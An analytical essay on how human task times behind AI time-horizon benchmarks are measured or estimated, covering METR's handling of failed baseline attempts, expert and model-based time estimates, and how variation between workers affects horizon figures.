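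Insiders are hard to use in a benchmark, however. Few people know any one codebase well, and a maintainer who has already fixed a bug can't give a fresh time for it. A benchmark with tasks from 50 organisations would need insiders from all of them. As a compromise, the time labels on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software issues, are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. The distinction between insiders and outsiders may matter less for very long tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI system with a one-month horizon might pick up context on the job as a new employee would.

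Top performers are the relevant comparison for claims that AI has overtaken human experts. They also matter for forecasts about AI research, because the work AI would speed up or replace is done by engineers at the leading labs. Such claims can be extremely sensitive to which people are tested. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different kind of horizon, the task length at which an AI system's success rate crosses that of people, and the figure in its title is more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on this measure would be 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level would move much less, from early to late 2026. Claims that AI has passed experts on long tasks should therefore wait until better-motivated experts have been timed.

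Many professionals now work with AI, so an expert's time could also be measured with AI assistance. An employer choosing between an AI system on its own and an employee with an AI assistant has no use for a time measured without the assistant. The assisted and unassisted times could differ greatly. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but infers this from the amount of code they merge, and others at METR disagree. The gain also depends on the work. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an AI agent did not help professional robotics developers complete more tasks or work faster, although it did well on one very repetitive task.

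AI-assisted time has a serious flaw as a yardstick for AI progress, though, because it shrinks as AI improves. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. An evaluator who timed people with Fable 5 would therefore record little more than half as many hours for the same work as one who timed people with Opus 4.6. Suppose a new model can do tasks that take an unaided person 16 hours, up from eight, and also lets people work twice as fast as the old model did. Measured by how long people take with the latest model, the horizon would not have grown.

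The unaided newcomer avoids this circularity, but may not stay a fixed reference either. One developer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If baseliners are out of practice at working without AI, they will take longer than the people METR timed for its 2025 study, and new tasks will appear longer than equally difficult old ones. METR could check this by having new baseliners repeat some of the old tasks.

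## What should be done with attempts that fail?

Some attempts by METR's baseliners end without a correct answer. METR excludes these, so it calculates a task's human time only from successful attempts. This hardly matters for easy tasks, because nearly everyone succeeds. On a hard task, the people who would need the most time are also the most likely to give up or run out of paid hours, so the average of the remaining times underestimates how long the task takes.

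A failed attempt still puts a lower limit on the time a person needs for a task. Someone who stops after six hours without finishing would have needed more than six. Statisticians call such an attempt censored because the full time is unknown.

Failures are common. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that 61% of human attempts on the full HCAST suite succeeded. Only 110 of the 189 tasks had even one success. Kwa and colleagues report that the success rate on longer tasks was often below 50%.

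METR's paper on its 2025 study reports 286 successes out of 558 attempts in one place and out of about 460 in another, which would make the success rate either 51% or 62%. The larger total covers HCAST and RE-Bench together, while the smaller one appears to cover HCAST alone. The 62% figure is better, because RE-Bench participants had no target to meet, so their hundred or so attempts don't belong in a success rate. The implied failure rate of 38% is still slightly too high, because METR also excluded some attempts for reasons other than failure.

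### Four attempts at one task

Suppose four people try a task. Two succeed, one in two hours and one in three, and the other two each give up after six hours. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the successful times, √(2 × 3), and lists the task at about 2.4 hours. The 12 hours spent on the failed attempts do not affect the result.

The simplest way to use all four attempts is a constant-rate model. It assumes that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next minute, no matter who they are or how long they have been at it. If people finish at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that someone is still working after t hours is e^(−λt). The likelihood of the four results together is then

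λe^(−2λ) × λe^(−3λ) × e^(−6λ) × e^(−6λ) = λ²e^(−17λ)

This is largest when λ is 2/17, or two successes in 17 hours of work. The mean time to success is therefore 17/2, or 8.5 hours. The median is the time at which e^(−λt) falls to one half, which is 8.5 × ln 2, or 5.9 hours.

The median is the fairer of the two to compare with METR's figure, because baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and the geometric mean of log-normal times estimates their median. So in this example, leaving out the failures makes the task look less than half as long as it is.

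A constant rate suits tasks that depend on hitting on the right idea, but it doesn't fit most programming work, since nobody finishes an eight-hour job in the first ten minutes. A log-normal model is more realistic and can also include the censored attempts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates how widely individual baseliners' times scatter around a task's true length. With that amount of scatter, the log-normal median for the four attempts is 5.1 hours. Here, counting the failures affects the estimate much more than which of the two models is used.

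Both models also assume that quitting is unrelated to how much longer a person would have needed. If the two who gave up lacked the skills and would never have finished, they have no completion time to estimate, and 2.4 hours may be about right for people who can do the task. If they quit because they could see days of work ahead, even 8.5 hours is too short.

When people quit early, their attempts provide very little information about how long the task takes. If the two had given up after half an hour instead of six hours, the constant-rate median would be 2.1 hours, below METR's figure, even though half the attempts still failed. A pay scheme that encourages people to quit early therefore loses information that no formula can fully recover.

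### Why METR drops them

Kwa and colleagues' practical reason is that METR would need far more attempts to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent. Their principled reason is that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the expertise for their task. Others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were interrupted or bored, and reviewers saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their ability. METR was trying to collect successful attempts, and its pay scheme rewarded quitting.

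This is a good reason to drop people whom METR matched badly. A web developer's failure to write code for a graphics processor doesn't show how long the task takes a specialist. It is a weaker reason to drop the others. Even random interruptions bias the average, because a slower attempt has more time to be interrupted. A baseliner who was qualified but got stuck, or stopped for the day, should count as a censored attempt.

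AI systems also give up on tasks. Kwa and colleagues examined the causes of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and attributed half to the model abandoning the task too soon, by submitting either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. METR counts such a run as a failure for the AI system but drops a person's attempt if it ends in a hasty wrong guess. This rule is more lenient towards people, though the causes may well differ, since a person might give up to move on to a better-paid task and o1 had no such reason.

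Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes biases the times downward, which makes AI systems look less capable than they are. They expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, and larger still if people failed for reasons that would also make a model fail, as on tasks that require some guessing. They add that METR may also be underestimating the pace of progress, because long tasks are the ones that measure recent models.

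Other errors, such as the baseliners' lack of context, make the listed times too long. The 2026 note on modelling assumptions adds that the longest listed times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. It estimates that correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by roughly 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The note also lists accounting for failed baselines as a reasonable change, but one that would have required rebuilding the statistical model. Nobody has shown which of these errors is larger, so it is unclear whether METR's longest tasks really take more or less time than listed.

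### Dividing by the success rate

METR has corrected for failures on other people's benchmarks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons for nine benchmarks, in areas from competition mathematics to self-driving. Where it had human success rates, it divided the human time by them:

adjusted time = average human time ÷ human success rate

The post defines the adjusted time as the expected total time spent if evaluators picked people at random, one after another, until someone succeeded. If half of people succeed, this takes two people on average, so the adjusted time is twice the time of one attempt.

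The four attempts above took 4.25 hours on average and half of them succeeded, so dividing the average time by the success rate gives 8.5 hours. This matches the constant-rate mean because both equal the total hours divided by the number of successes. The relay of people assumes only that each new person is drawn at random from the same group and that someone notices when an attempt has failed, so it doesn't require a constant rate.

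But the average has to include the failed attempts. Dividing the average of the two successful times, 2.5 hours, by one half gives only five hours, because it assumes that the failures took no longer than the successes. The adjusted time measures labour per success, not how long any one person takes. An employer who must pay the contractors who fail would want this number, but it is more debatable as a rating of difficulty.

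The correction is small for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer chores. People succeeded on 72.36% of them, so a two-minute chore counts as about two minutes and 46 seconds. The correction is much larger for the AIME, a three-hour American mathematics contest with 15 questions. METR had no timings for individual questions, so it assumed that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. It also assumed that a strong contestant gets the first question right 98% of the time and the last only 10% of the time. If the first question is also the shortest and the last the longest, the correction makes the last 49 times as long as the first instead of five times, and most of that difference comes from the assumed success rates.

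METR didn't apply the correction to its own suite, again because many of its baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to models. According to the post, this may make METR's horizons look short next to those from other domains. The effect is too small to change the post's main comparison. Correcting for a success rate of 62% would lengthen METR's task times by about 60% on average, while horizons on computer chores were 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software and reasoning tasks.

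The effect on growth could be more serious, because people succeed less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted their baseliners' success rates with the same kind of curve they use for AI systems. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post that builds on this curve, puts people's success rate at 50% on 98-minute tasks and 22% on 16-hour tasks. Those two points determine the rest of the curve, and dividing by its success rates gives the following lengths.

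| METR's human time | Baseliners' success rate on the curve | Human time ÷ success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 78% | 13 minutes |
| 1 hour | 57% | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| 4 hours | 38% | 10.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 22% | 73 hours |

Going from one hour to 16 is four doublings on METR's scale but about 5.4 on the corrected one, so a doubling time of seven months over that range would shrink to just over five. The correction treats every failure as genuine, which METR disputes, so the true effect may well be smaller. But if even some of the failures are genuine, METR's method shortens the longest tasks most. That makes it hard to accept, without further evidence, Tadepalli's judgement that counting only successes makes all the tasks look shorter with no clear effect on the spread of their lengths.

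### Do people have a time horizon?

The baseliners' curve gives a human time horizon where it crosses 50%, calculated the same way as an AI system's. Kwa and colleagues put it at around 1.5 hours. They would have expected about eight, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, and someone with eight hours should finish a typical eight-hour task about half the time. If the 1.5-hour figure was taken at face value, the best AI systems would overtake people within seven months. GPT-5 passed 1.5 hours in August 2025, with a horizon of 137 minutes.

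Kwa and colleagues at METR call the figure artificially low, for the same reasons that they drop failed attempts, and warn against comparing it directly with the horizons of AI models. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* stresses how much shorter horizons become when the work has to be reliable. The essay considers the objection that people are unreliable too, since the baseliners succeeded only about 50% of the time on one-hour tasks, but it accepts METR's caveats and keeps to its argument.

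*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes the opposite view. It objects that METR's 50% standard is not based on how often people succeed. If people succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks, an AI system that succeeds at 30% is ahead of them, yet METR would put its horizon below 16 hours. And since people's success rate falls as tasks get longer, an AI system could be better than people at every length and still not reach 50% on the longest tasks. The post therefore measures an AI system's horizon as the task length at which its success-rate curve crosses the human one, the measure on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 444 billion minutes.

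Setting the two success rates equal gives the crossing point t:

log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

Here h₁ and β₁ are the AI system's 50% horizon and the steepness of its curve, and h₂ and β₂ are the same quantities for people. With base-2 logarithms, the steepness is 0.58 for GPT-5 and 0.39 for the baseliners. Their horizons are 137 and 98 minutes, respectively, so the curves cross at about four and a half hours, the same value given in the post.

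The denominator is the difference between the two slopes, so when they are nearly equal, a small change in either one moves the crossing point a long way. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.40, against 0.38 for people on the post's unrounded figures, and this small difference produces its horizon of 444 billion minutes. If the human slope were 0.36, with the same 98-minute horizon, the formula would give about five million minutes, or nine years. At 444 billion minutes, people would succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts, so the comparison is between two success rates of practically zero. The post warns against reading much into the number.

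The post gets a much lower figure for Claude, 35.9 minutes, by assuming that better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, which makes the human curve fall more slowly. This puts Claude slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose figure is 39.4 minutes. On the measured baseline, Claude's figure was a billion times as large as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

The success rates behind these crossing points are much less dramatic. They follow from the post's figures and the same curves.

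| Human time of the task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Baseliners as measured | Hypothetical better-motivated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 57% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 38% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 22% | 50% |

Claude is ahead of the measured baseliners by 11 to 15 percentage points at all three lengths. It is behind the hypothetical ones by 3 points on one-hour tasks and 17 points on 16-hour tasks. These gaps are easier to interpret than a crossing point, and they stay finite even when the two curves are parallel.

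The post's forecasts of when AI systems will be more reliable than people at every task length depend less on how motivated people were than on the method of extrapolation. The forecast date is September 2026 against the measured baseliners, and April 2027 if people could do 80% of 16-hour tasks. Both dates come from fitting a curve that rises to infinity on a particular day. When the post instead extended the very noisy trend in the AI systems' slopes, the systems did not catch up with the measured human slope until about 2029.

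The post is right that a claim about human-level AI needs a measured human success rate, and that 50% is an arbitrary substitute. As METR acknowledges, its data can't provide that rate, because METR set out to collect successful times and rewarded people for leaving. Whether Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead of capable professionals on 16-hour tasks depends on how many of the baseliners who failed could have finished if they'd had a good reason to stay. METR could use its recordings to sort the failed attempts by cause before paying anyone to repeat them.

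## What is done when nobody has been timed?

Some tasks have no human time because everyone who tried them failed or nobody tried. On the full HCAST suite, 79 of the 189 tasks had no successful attempt. For such tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Other benchmark makers estimate times by having annotators choose a range, by calculating the hours from a document's edit history, or by inferring them from how well AI models do. All of these numbers can go into the time-horizon formula, which doesn't distinguish estimates from measured times.

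### Experts' estimates

Estimates are rarely checked against actual times, but *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy et al., 2026) reports both. Each of its 25 tasks is to build a financial model, a large spreadsheet for valuing a company or a deal. Finance professionals helped design the tasks, and the estimates averaged 12.5 hours. Experts then built ten of the models from scratch, two of each type. They took 18.3 hours on average, 46% longer than estimated.

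| Type of model | Estimated hours | Hours taken (two tasks) | Average taken ÷ middle of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-statement (forecasts of a company's accounts) | 13–16 | 35 and 35 | 2.4 |
| Merger | 12–16 | 20 and 17 | 1.3 |
| Leveraged buyout (a purchase with borrowed money) | 11–15 | 19 and 21 | 1.5 |
| Lender (whether a company can repay a loan) | 10–12 | 7.5 and 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Discounted cash flow (value from future earnings) | 8–10 | 11 and 11 | 1.2 |

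None of the ten times fell within the estimated range. The two three-statement models account for much of the gap. Without them, the experts took about 20% longer than the middle of the estimates. No single correction would fix all the estimates. The lender models took seven hours against an estimate of 11, and multiplying every estimate by 1.46 would raise theirs to 16.

The estimates put the five types in nearly the right order but understated the differences between them. The type with the highest estimate was expected to take 1.6 times as long as the type with the lowest, but the slowest type actually took five times as long as the fastest. An AI system that advanced from the fastest type to the slowest would have gone through more than two doublings in actual hours, but less than half a doubling by the estimates for those same two types. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the tasks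 that turn out longest tend to be the ones that went unexpectedly badly.

The actual hours are rough too. Krumdick and colleagues list one time per task, in whole or half hours, so we can't tell whether the task was long or the expert was slow. The experts' models scored only 77% on average, and the graders thought one would have to be rebuilt from scratch. Fully correct models might have taken longer to build.

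Estimates can also be too long. In a comparison of benchmarks, Krumdick and colleagues list an estimated time of 1.8 hours per task for APEX-Agents and an actual time of 1.4 hours. They list only estimates for two other benchmarks, GDPval and Toolathlon.

### Annotators' time ranges

A range is easier to estimate than an exact time. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues, and annotators put each into one of four groups: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. This is quick and doesn't imply more precision than a guess can have. But the two middle groups each span a factor of four, and the last has no upper limit.

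Kwa and colleagues had contractors do six of the issues. Four were labeled "under 15 minutes", and these took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Only one of the four labels was right, and the geometric mean of these times is about 33 minutes, more than twice the label's upper limit. The other two issues had longer labels, and both times fell within the labeled range.

An error in the times for easy tasks alone affects the estimated growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from the labels, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. They attribute the difference to underestimates of how long the easy issues take.

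The six timings suggest that this could be enough to explain it. Suppose AI systems progress from the easiest group, labelled "under 15 minutes", to issues that take two hours. If the easiest issues take seven minutes, the systems' horizon has grown 17-fold, or 4.1 doublings. If they really take 33 minutes, it has grown 3.6-fold, or 1.9 doublings. The same progress then implies a doubling time 2.2 times as long, or about 154 days instead of 70. Only four short issues were timed, so the closeness of this result to 143 days is partly luck.

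The annotators may have been right, though. Their labels are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors are usually newcomers, and in METR's experiment on its own repository, newcomers took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers. A similar delay here would roughly account for the 67 and 84 minutes, and it would matter much less on an issue that takes three hours. In that case, the mistake was to put the annotators' estimates on a scale made for newcomers.

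The online summary *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* cites SWE-bench Verified as a separate dataset that shows a similar trend. The SWE-bench Verified results support the finding that horizons grow exponentially, but they are poor evidence for how fast, since the doubling times from the two datasets differ by a factor of two.

### Times recovered from other work

Even when benchmark makers don't time anyone, they often have people complete the tasks to make sure that they are possible. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) had two annotators independently complete each of 108 computer workflows. In one of these, the user claims expenses by matching noisy receipts to emails and bank records, and has to react to a new message that arrives halfway through. The paper puts the median task at about 1.6 hours of active operation, 48 times as long as the two-minute chores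 of the original OSWorld.

Having two people complete each task catches impossible tasks and, if both are timed, gives a first idea of how much people differ. But these annotators were also looking for faults in the instructions and the scoring, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. Most of the tasks came from a small, internally trained group who had learned the software from tutorials and documentation, so it is unclear whether the people checking the tasks worked as fast as professionals. METR left its own checking runs out of its measured human times, so using such runs for tasks without a baseline clearly gives lower-quality estimates than measured times.

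XLANG Lab also describes 69.6% of the tasks as "estimated" to take a skilled user more than an hour, which suggests that some of the times were not measured. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 69.6%, so this percentage must refer to a slightly different set of tasks.

Edit logs are another by-product, and they are the source of the human times for the KNOWS benchmark. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, which has 110 tasks that involve searching the web and turning the findings into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One task is to make a seven-slide introduction to the history of video games for 12-year-olds, with sources and pictures. The work takes place in Google Workspace, which keeps a history of changes to each file.

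A big advantage of a log is that it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Gill and colleagues can only estimate that writing a KNOWS task took them between nine and 18 hours, even though it was their own work.

An edit log doesn't show whether someone was working between two edits. Suppose a person changes a document at 10:00, 10:05, 10:12, 10:50 and 10:58. The task took 58 minutes if they spent the 38-minute gap reading sources, but only 20 if they were at lunch. Any rule for handling gaps will get some of them wrong, and the choice of rule could change the recorded time by a factor of two or three.

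The log also starts too late for people who read before they write. Every KNOWS task requires at least five pieces of information from at least two websites. Someone who collects these before opening the document will appear faster than someone who pastes in notes along the way, even if both take the same total time. Edit logs are therefore better suited to tasks that consist mostly of editing.

### Asking a language model

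A language model can estimate the length of any task at almost no cost. *WeirdML time horizons* uses models to predict how long a median AI researcher would need, without AI help, to do a set of machine learning tasks. The post acknowledges that nobody has measured the real times. Its author also estimated times for three of the tasks, and the models' predictions were much higher, especially for high scores. Since both sets of numbers are estimates, comparing them can't show which is closer to the truth.

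In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach on more tasks. They gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each task's description, along with reference points for how long such tasks take, and asked how many minutes an expert would need. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles from competitions, the models ranked the tasks by length roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictions were bunched together and hardly separated long issues from short ones.

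If a model always guessed twice the true time, evaluators could halve its guesses. Bunching is harder to correct because bunched guesses contain little information about which tasks are long. The finance experts' estimates had a milder form of the same problem.

### Inferring human time from AI results

In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues estimate how long a task takes people by looking at which AI models can do it, instead of asking the models for a time. If tasks that are harder for AI also take people longer, a task that only the best models solve should have a long human time.

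The first step is Item Response Theory, the method from psychometrics that METR adapted for its horizons. Liu and colleagues collected successes and failures from several benchmarks and fitted this formula:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of success. No human has been involved so far. The abilities and difficulties also have no unit, and adding five to all of them would leave the predicted chances of success unchanged.

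The second step supplies the unit. METR's 170 tasks already have human times, so Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line through them:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

Each additional point of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. If a task takes people ten minutes, a task three points harder should take them 2.26³ times as long, or about an hour and 55 minutes. The line can then convert the difficulty of a task in any other benchmark into hours.

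The line fits METR's tasks well, with difficulty accounting for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, so even a good fit leaves large errors on individual tasks. If the tasks were spread evenly along the logarithmic scale, the typical error would be about a factor of four. Much of the fit comes from distinguishing tasks that take seconds from tasks that take hours, which people can do without AI results.

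The line may also be least informative in a range where evaluators would like to use it. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so it is hard to tell from a task's difficulty where in that range it belongs.

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on two benchmarks with human times of some kind. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions rose from each time range to the next and matched the labels much better than language models' guesses did. But the times of METR's contractors contradicted those labels on three of four short issues. The test therefore shows that BRIDGE can reproduce annotators' estimates. On those three issues, a method that predicted the contractors' times perfectly would have scored worse than one that reproduced the labels.

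In the Cybench test, which uses real times, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time, although the R² was only 0.45. Each recorded time is that of the first team to solve the puzzle in a competition, whereas the line was fitted to the times of METR's contractors. Contractors would probably take longer than those teams, so predictions that match the recorded times are probably too short for contractors.

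Liu and colleagues also had to leave out every Cybench task that no model had solved. Without any successes, the formula can be used to show that a task is hard but not to estimate how hard. This seriously limits the method, because long tasks at the edge of what AI can do are the ones that most need a substitute for human timing.

### Is BRIDGE circular?

Using BRIDGE's times to rate AI models raises a further problem, because a model's horizon is supposed to compare AI with people. BRIDGE estimates a model's ability from its successes and uses the line to convert that ability into hours. The only human data come from METR's 170 tasks, so on any other benchmark the "human time" is a measure of how hard the tasks are for AI, converted into hours.

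The original OSWorld, which Liu and colleagues didn't include, illustrates what could go wrong. In early 2025, the best AI systems did no better on its two-minute computer chores than on programming tasks that take people an hour. From these results, BRIDGE would have estimated that a typical chore takes a person an hour or more. The AI systems' weakness at these chores would have been recorded as a long human time, and their horizon on computer chores would have looked normal.

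The estimated growth rate also depends partly on METR's data. Liu and colleagues find that horizons double about every six months and call this "independent validation" of their approach, since METR had found about seven. Their estimates of the models' rising ability come partly from other benchmarks, but the conversion from ability into hours comes from METR's human times. Each additional point of ability corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a horizon doubles whenever the best ability rises by 0.85 points. If METR's times had produced a factor of three instead, the same AI results would have given a doubling time of about four and a half months.

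Liu and colleagues also justify the straight line partly by METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. This matters less because they checked the line directly against METR's tasks, and it fit. They also show that the difficulty ratings are stable. When they removed 70% of the results, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. However, a stable rating of difficulty for AI can still predict human time poorly.

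BRIDGE is more useful for deciding whom to time and on what. If most models fail an issue that annotators estimated would take under 15 minutes, either the estimate is wrong or the issue is unusually hard for AI. Timing a few people on it would show which. But evaluators can't use the inferred times to find out whether a kind of work is harder for AI than for people, because BRIDGE infers those times by assuming that tasks that are harder for models take people longer.

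### Tasks of days and weeks

For tasks of eight hours or more, METR has mostly had to rely on informed guesses of how long a person would take. The newsletter Understanding AI says that METR "didn't just guess", which is fair for the shorter tasks.

The money and time required explain why long tasks go untimed. In METR's 2025 data, about 22% of attempts at 16-hour tasks succeeded. At that rate, getting four successful times would take about 18 attempts. If each lasted 16 hours, one task would cost around $29,000 at METR's advertised hourly rate, before bonuses. METR would also have had to lift its eight-hour limit on paid time. A month-long task would take each person a month, if specialists could be found who were free for that long.

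METR could mostly avoid estimating times at first because, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. As AI systems improved, METR had to add longer tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of January 2026 has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but the number with measured times fell from six to five, so all of the net growth came from tasks with estimated times. Experts' estimates are used for 84% of these long tasks, compared with about 29% of the whole suite of 228.

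The additional tasks appeared to make the results more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its horizon with the old suite to 2.3 times with the new one. METR calculates these intervals by resampling the tasks and the AI runs at random, but it treats each human time as exact. Adding a task can therefore narrow the interval even if nobody has measured how long the task takes. When ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including the estimated ones, the intervals became 14% wider.

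That correction is modest, but it deals with errors that partly cancel out across tasks, which a shared error would not. If METR's experts underestimated long software tasks as much as the finance experts underestimated the time their financial models took, METR's times for nearly all the long tasks would be too short, and so would the best systems' horizons. Nobody knows whether they did, because only the few timed tasks could show it. Finance is also a weak guide to software, where METR's experts might just as well guess too high.

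Even with exact human times, there would be too few long tasks. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers about 3.6 doublings, or two years of progress at the long-run rate. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimates above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved all but five of them at least once, which makes it very hard to tell where its abilities end.

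With so little data on the longest tasks, the estimates also depend more on how they are calculated. In March 2026, METR reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but concluded from the results that AI was improving faster than had been expected in January. That seems right, since solving 14 of 19 tasks is impressive whether they take people six hours or 20.

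For tasks that take several weeks, it is also less clear what the experts should estimate. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a month-long project divides fairly well into parts. One person might need a month for work that a team would finish in a week. A colleague of Cotra's has therefore proposed rating long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. This may better reflect the work's difficulty. But measuring it would be even more expensive, since evaluators would have to hire several teams to do the same project, so in practice they would probably estimate it too.

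METR's update of November 2026 has much longer tasks than Time Horizon 1.1, and its title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Kinniment and colleagues cover "difficulty estimation" and baselining together in an appendix. The reported result, that the best models can finish about a work week's worth of human work, can be no more reliable than the ratings of those tasks.

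A constant error in the ratings would have a limited effect on forecasts. In the online summary of its 2025 study, METR estimated that a tenfold error would shift forecasts by about two years, on a trend that doubled every seven months. If horizons now double every 3.6 months, as reported in November, the same error would shift forecasts by one year. If the ratings were twice as high as they should be, AI would be less than four months later than METR's figures suggest in reaching tasks that really take a person a work week. The error would matter more to an employer who wants to hand over a week's work today, because the system could be relied on only for tasks half as long as the rating implies.

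## How much do workers differ, and how far does that move the results?

Two competent people can take very different amounts of time to do the same task, so timing them doesn't settle how long it takes. ErnestScribbler puts the spread between METR's baseliners at a factor of 2.3. If this factor is one standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) on the logarithmic scale, then on a task with a median time of two hours, about two thirds of successful attempts take between 52 minutes and four hours 36 minutes. When two baseliners both finish a task, there is an even chance that the slower one took more than 2.2 times as long.

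Barry (METR, 2026) found almost the same figure in a note on modelling assumptions. Among tasks that several people had finished, the spread was about 2.2, which puts 80% of attempts within roughly a factor of three of the task's true length. Both figures cover only successful attempts, and METR stopped paying after eight hours, so the spread in how long people would have needed is probably wider.

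### Why the times are roughly log-normal

Kwa and colleagues describe the baseliners' times as roughly log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The times themselves can't follow one, because no time can be below zero, but some can be very long.

A log-normal shape arises when many independent influences multiply the time instead of adding to it. Someone who knows the programming language well is faster at every step, and someone who starts with the wrong approach may do most of the work twice. Suppose three such influences each make a two-hour task either 1.5 times as long or 1.5 times as short. The task takes six hours 45 minutes if all three go badly and about 36 minutes if all three go well. The first time is four hours 45 minutes over two hours and the second is only an hour and 24 minutes under, but both differ from two hours by the same factor of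 about 3.4. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, and sums of many independent influences tend towards a bell curve, so the logarithm of the completion time does too.

Barry found that the log-normal model fits METR's data reasonably well, and that the relative spread is not clearly larger on long tasks than on short ones. The uncertainty therefore grows roughly in proportion to task length, from minutes on a ten-minute task to hours on a four-hour task.

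The best-known figure for how much programmers differ is 28 to 1, much larger than 2.3. It comes from Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), who had 12 experienced programmers write and debug the same programs. The slowest took 170 hours to debug one of the programs, and the fastest took six. Lutz Prechelt showed in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (1999) that this ratio compares people who worked under different conditions. Some had an interactive terminal while others submitted their programs and waited for the results, and they didn't all use the same programming language.

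The ratio of the slowest time to the fastest also grows with the number of people. With a spread of 2.3, the ratio would typically be about 15 among 12 people and 65 among 100, even though the people are no more varied. Prechelt instead compared the median of the slowest quarter with the median of the fastest quarter. Across many experiments, that ratio was usually between two and three and rarely above four.

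The spread among METR's baseliners implies a ratio of six or seven on Prechelt's measure, so these workers differ more than the people in most of those experiments. The larger difference is plausible because Prechelt's data came mostly from students with similar training, while METR sometimes gave people tasks only loosely related to their expertise.

### How many attempts does a task need?

Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but slowly. The standard deviation of an average of n independent values is the standard deviation of one value divided by √n. METR's geometric mean averages logarithms, so the calculation has to use them too:

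typical error factor = e^(ln 2.3 / √n) = 2.3^(1/√n)

The natural logarithm of 2.3 is 0.83. With four attempts, this shrinks to 0.42, and e^0.42 is about 1.5. With 16 attempts, it shrinks to 0.21, which gives about 1.2. The last column below shows the resulting range for a task that METR lists at four hours. The true median would lie outside that range about a third of the time.

| Successful attempts | Typical error factor | Likely range for a task listed at four hours |
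|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 hour 44 minutes to 9 hours 12 minutes |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 hours 38 minutes to 6 hours 4 minutes |
| 16 | 1.2 | 3 hours 15 minutes to 4 hours 56 minutes |

Getting the factor down to 1.1 would take about 76 successful attempts. Nobody will pay for that many on a long task, so benchmark times for individual tasks will stay uncertain.

Time estimates are less reliable than timings, but still of some use. Barry compared METR's advance estimates with the times of people who later finished the same tasks, and found 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. By the same calculation as above, one timed attempt is as informative as nearly two independent estimates. But the comparison covers only tasks that somebody finished. METR relies on estimates mostly for tasks that nobody has finished, and those may be harder to estimate.

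An AI system's horizon depends on many tasks, so independent errors in the human completion times largely cancel out. If 20 tasks determine a horizon and each time is off by a typical factor of 1.5, their average is off by only about 9%. But if the times are all too long or all too short, the errors don't cancel, however many tasks there are.

### What an error does to a horizon

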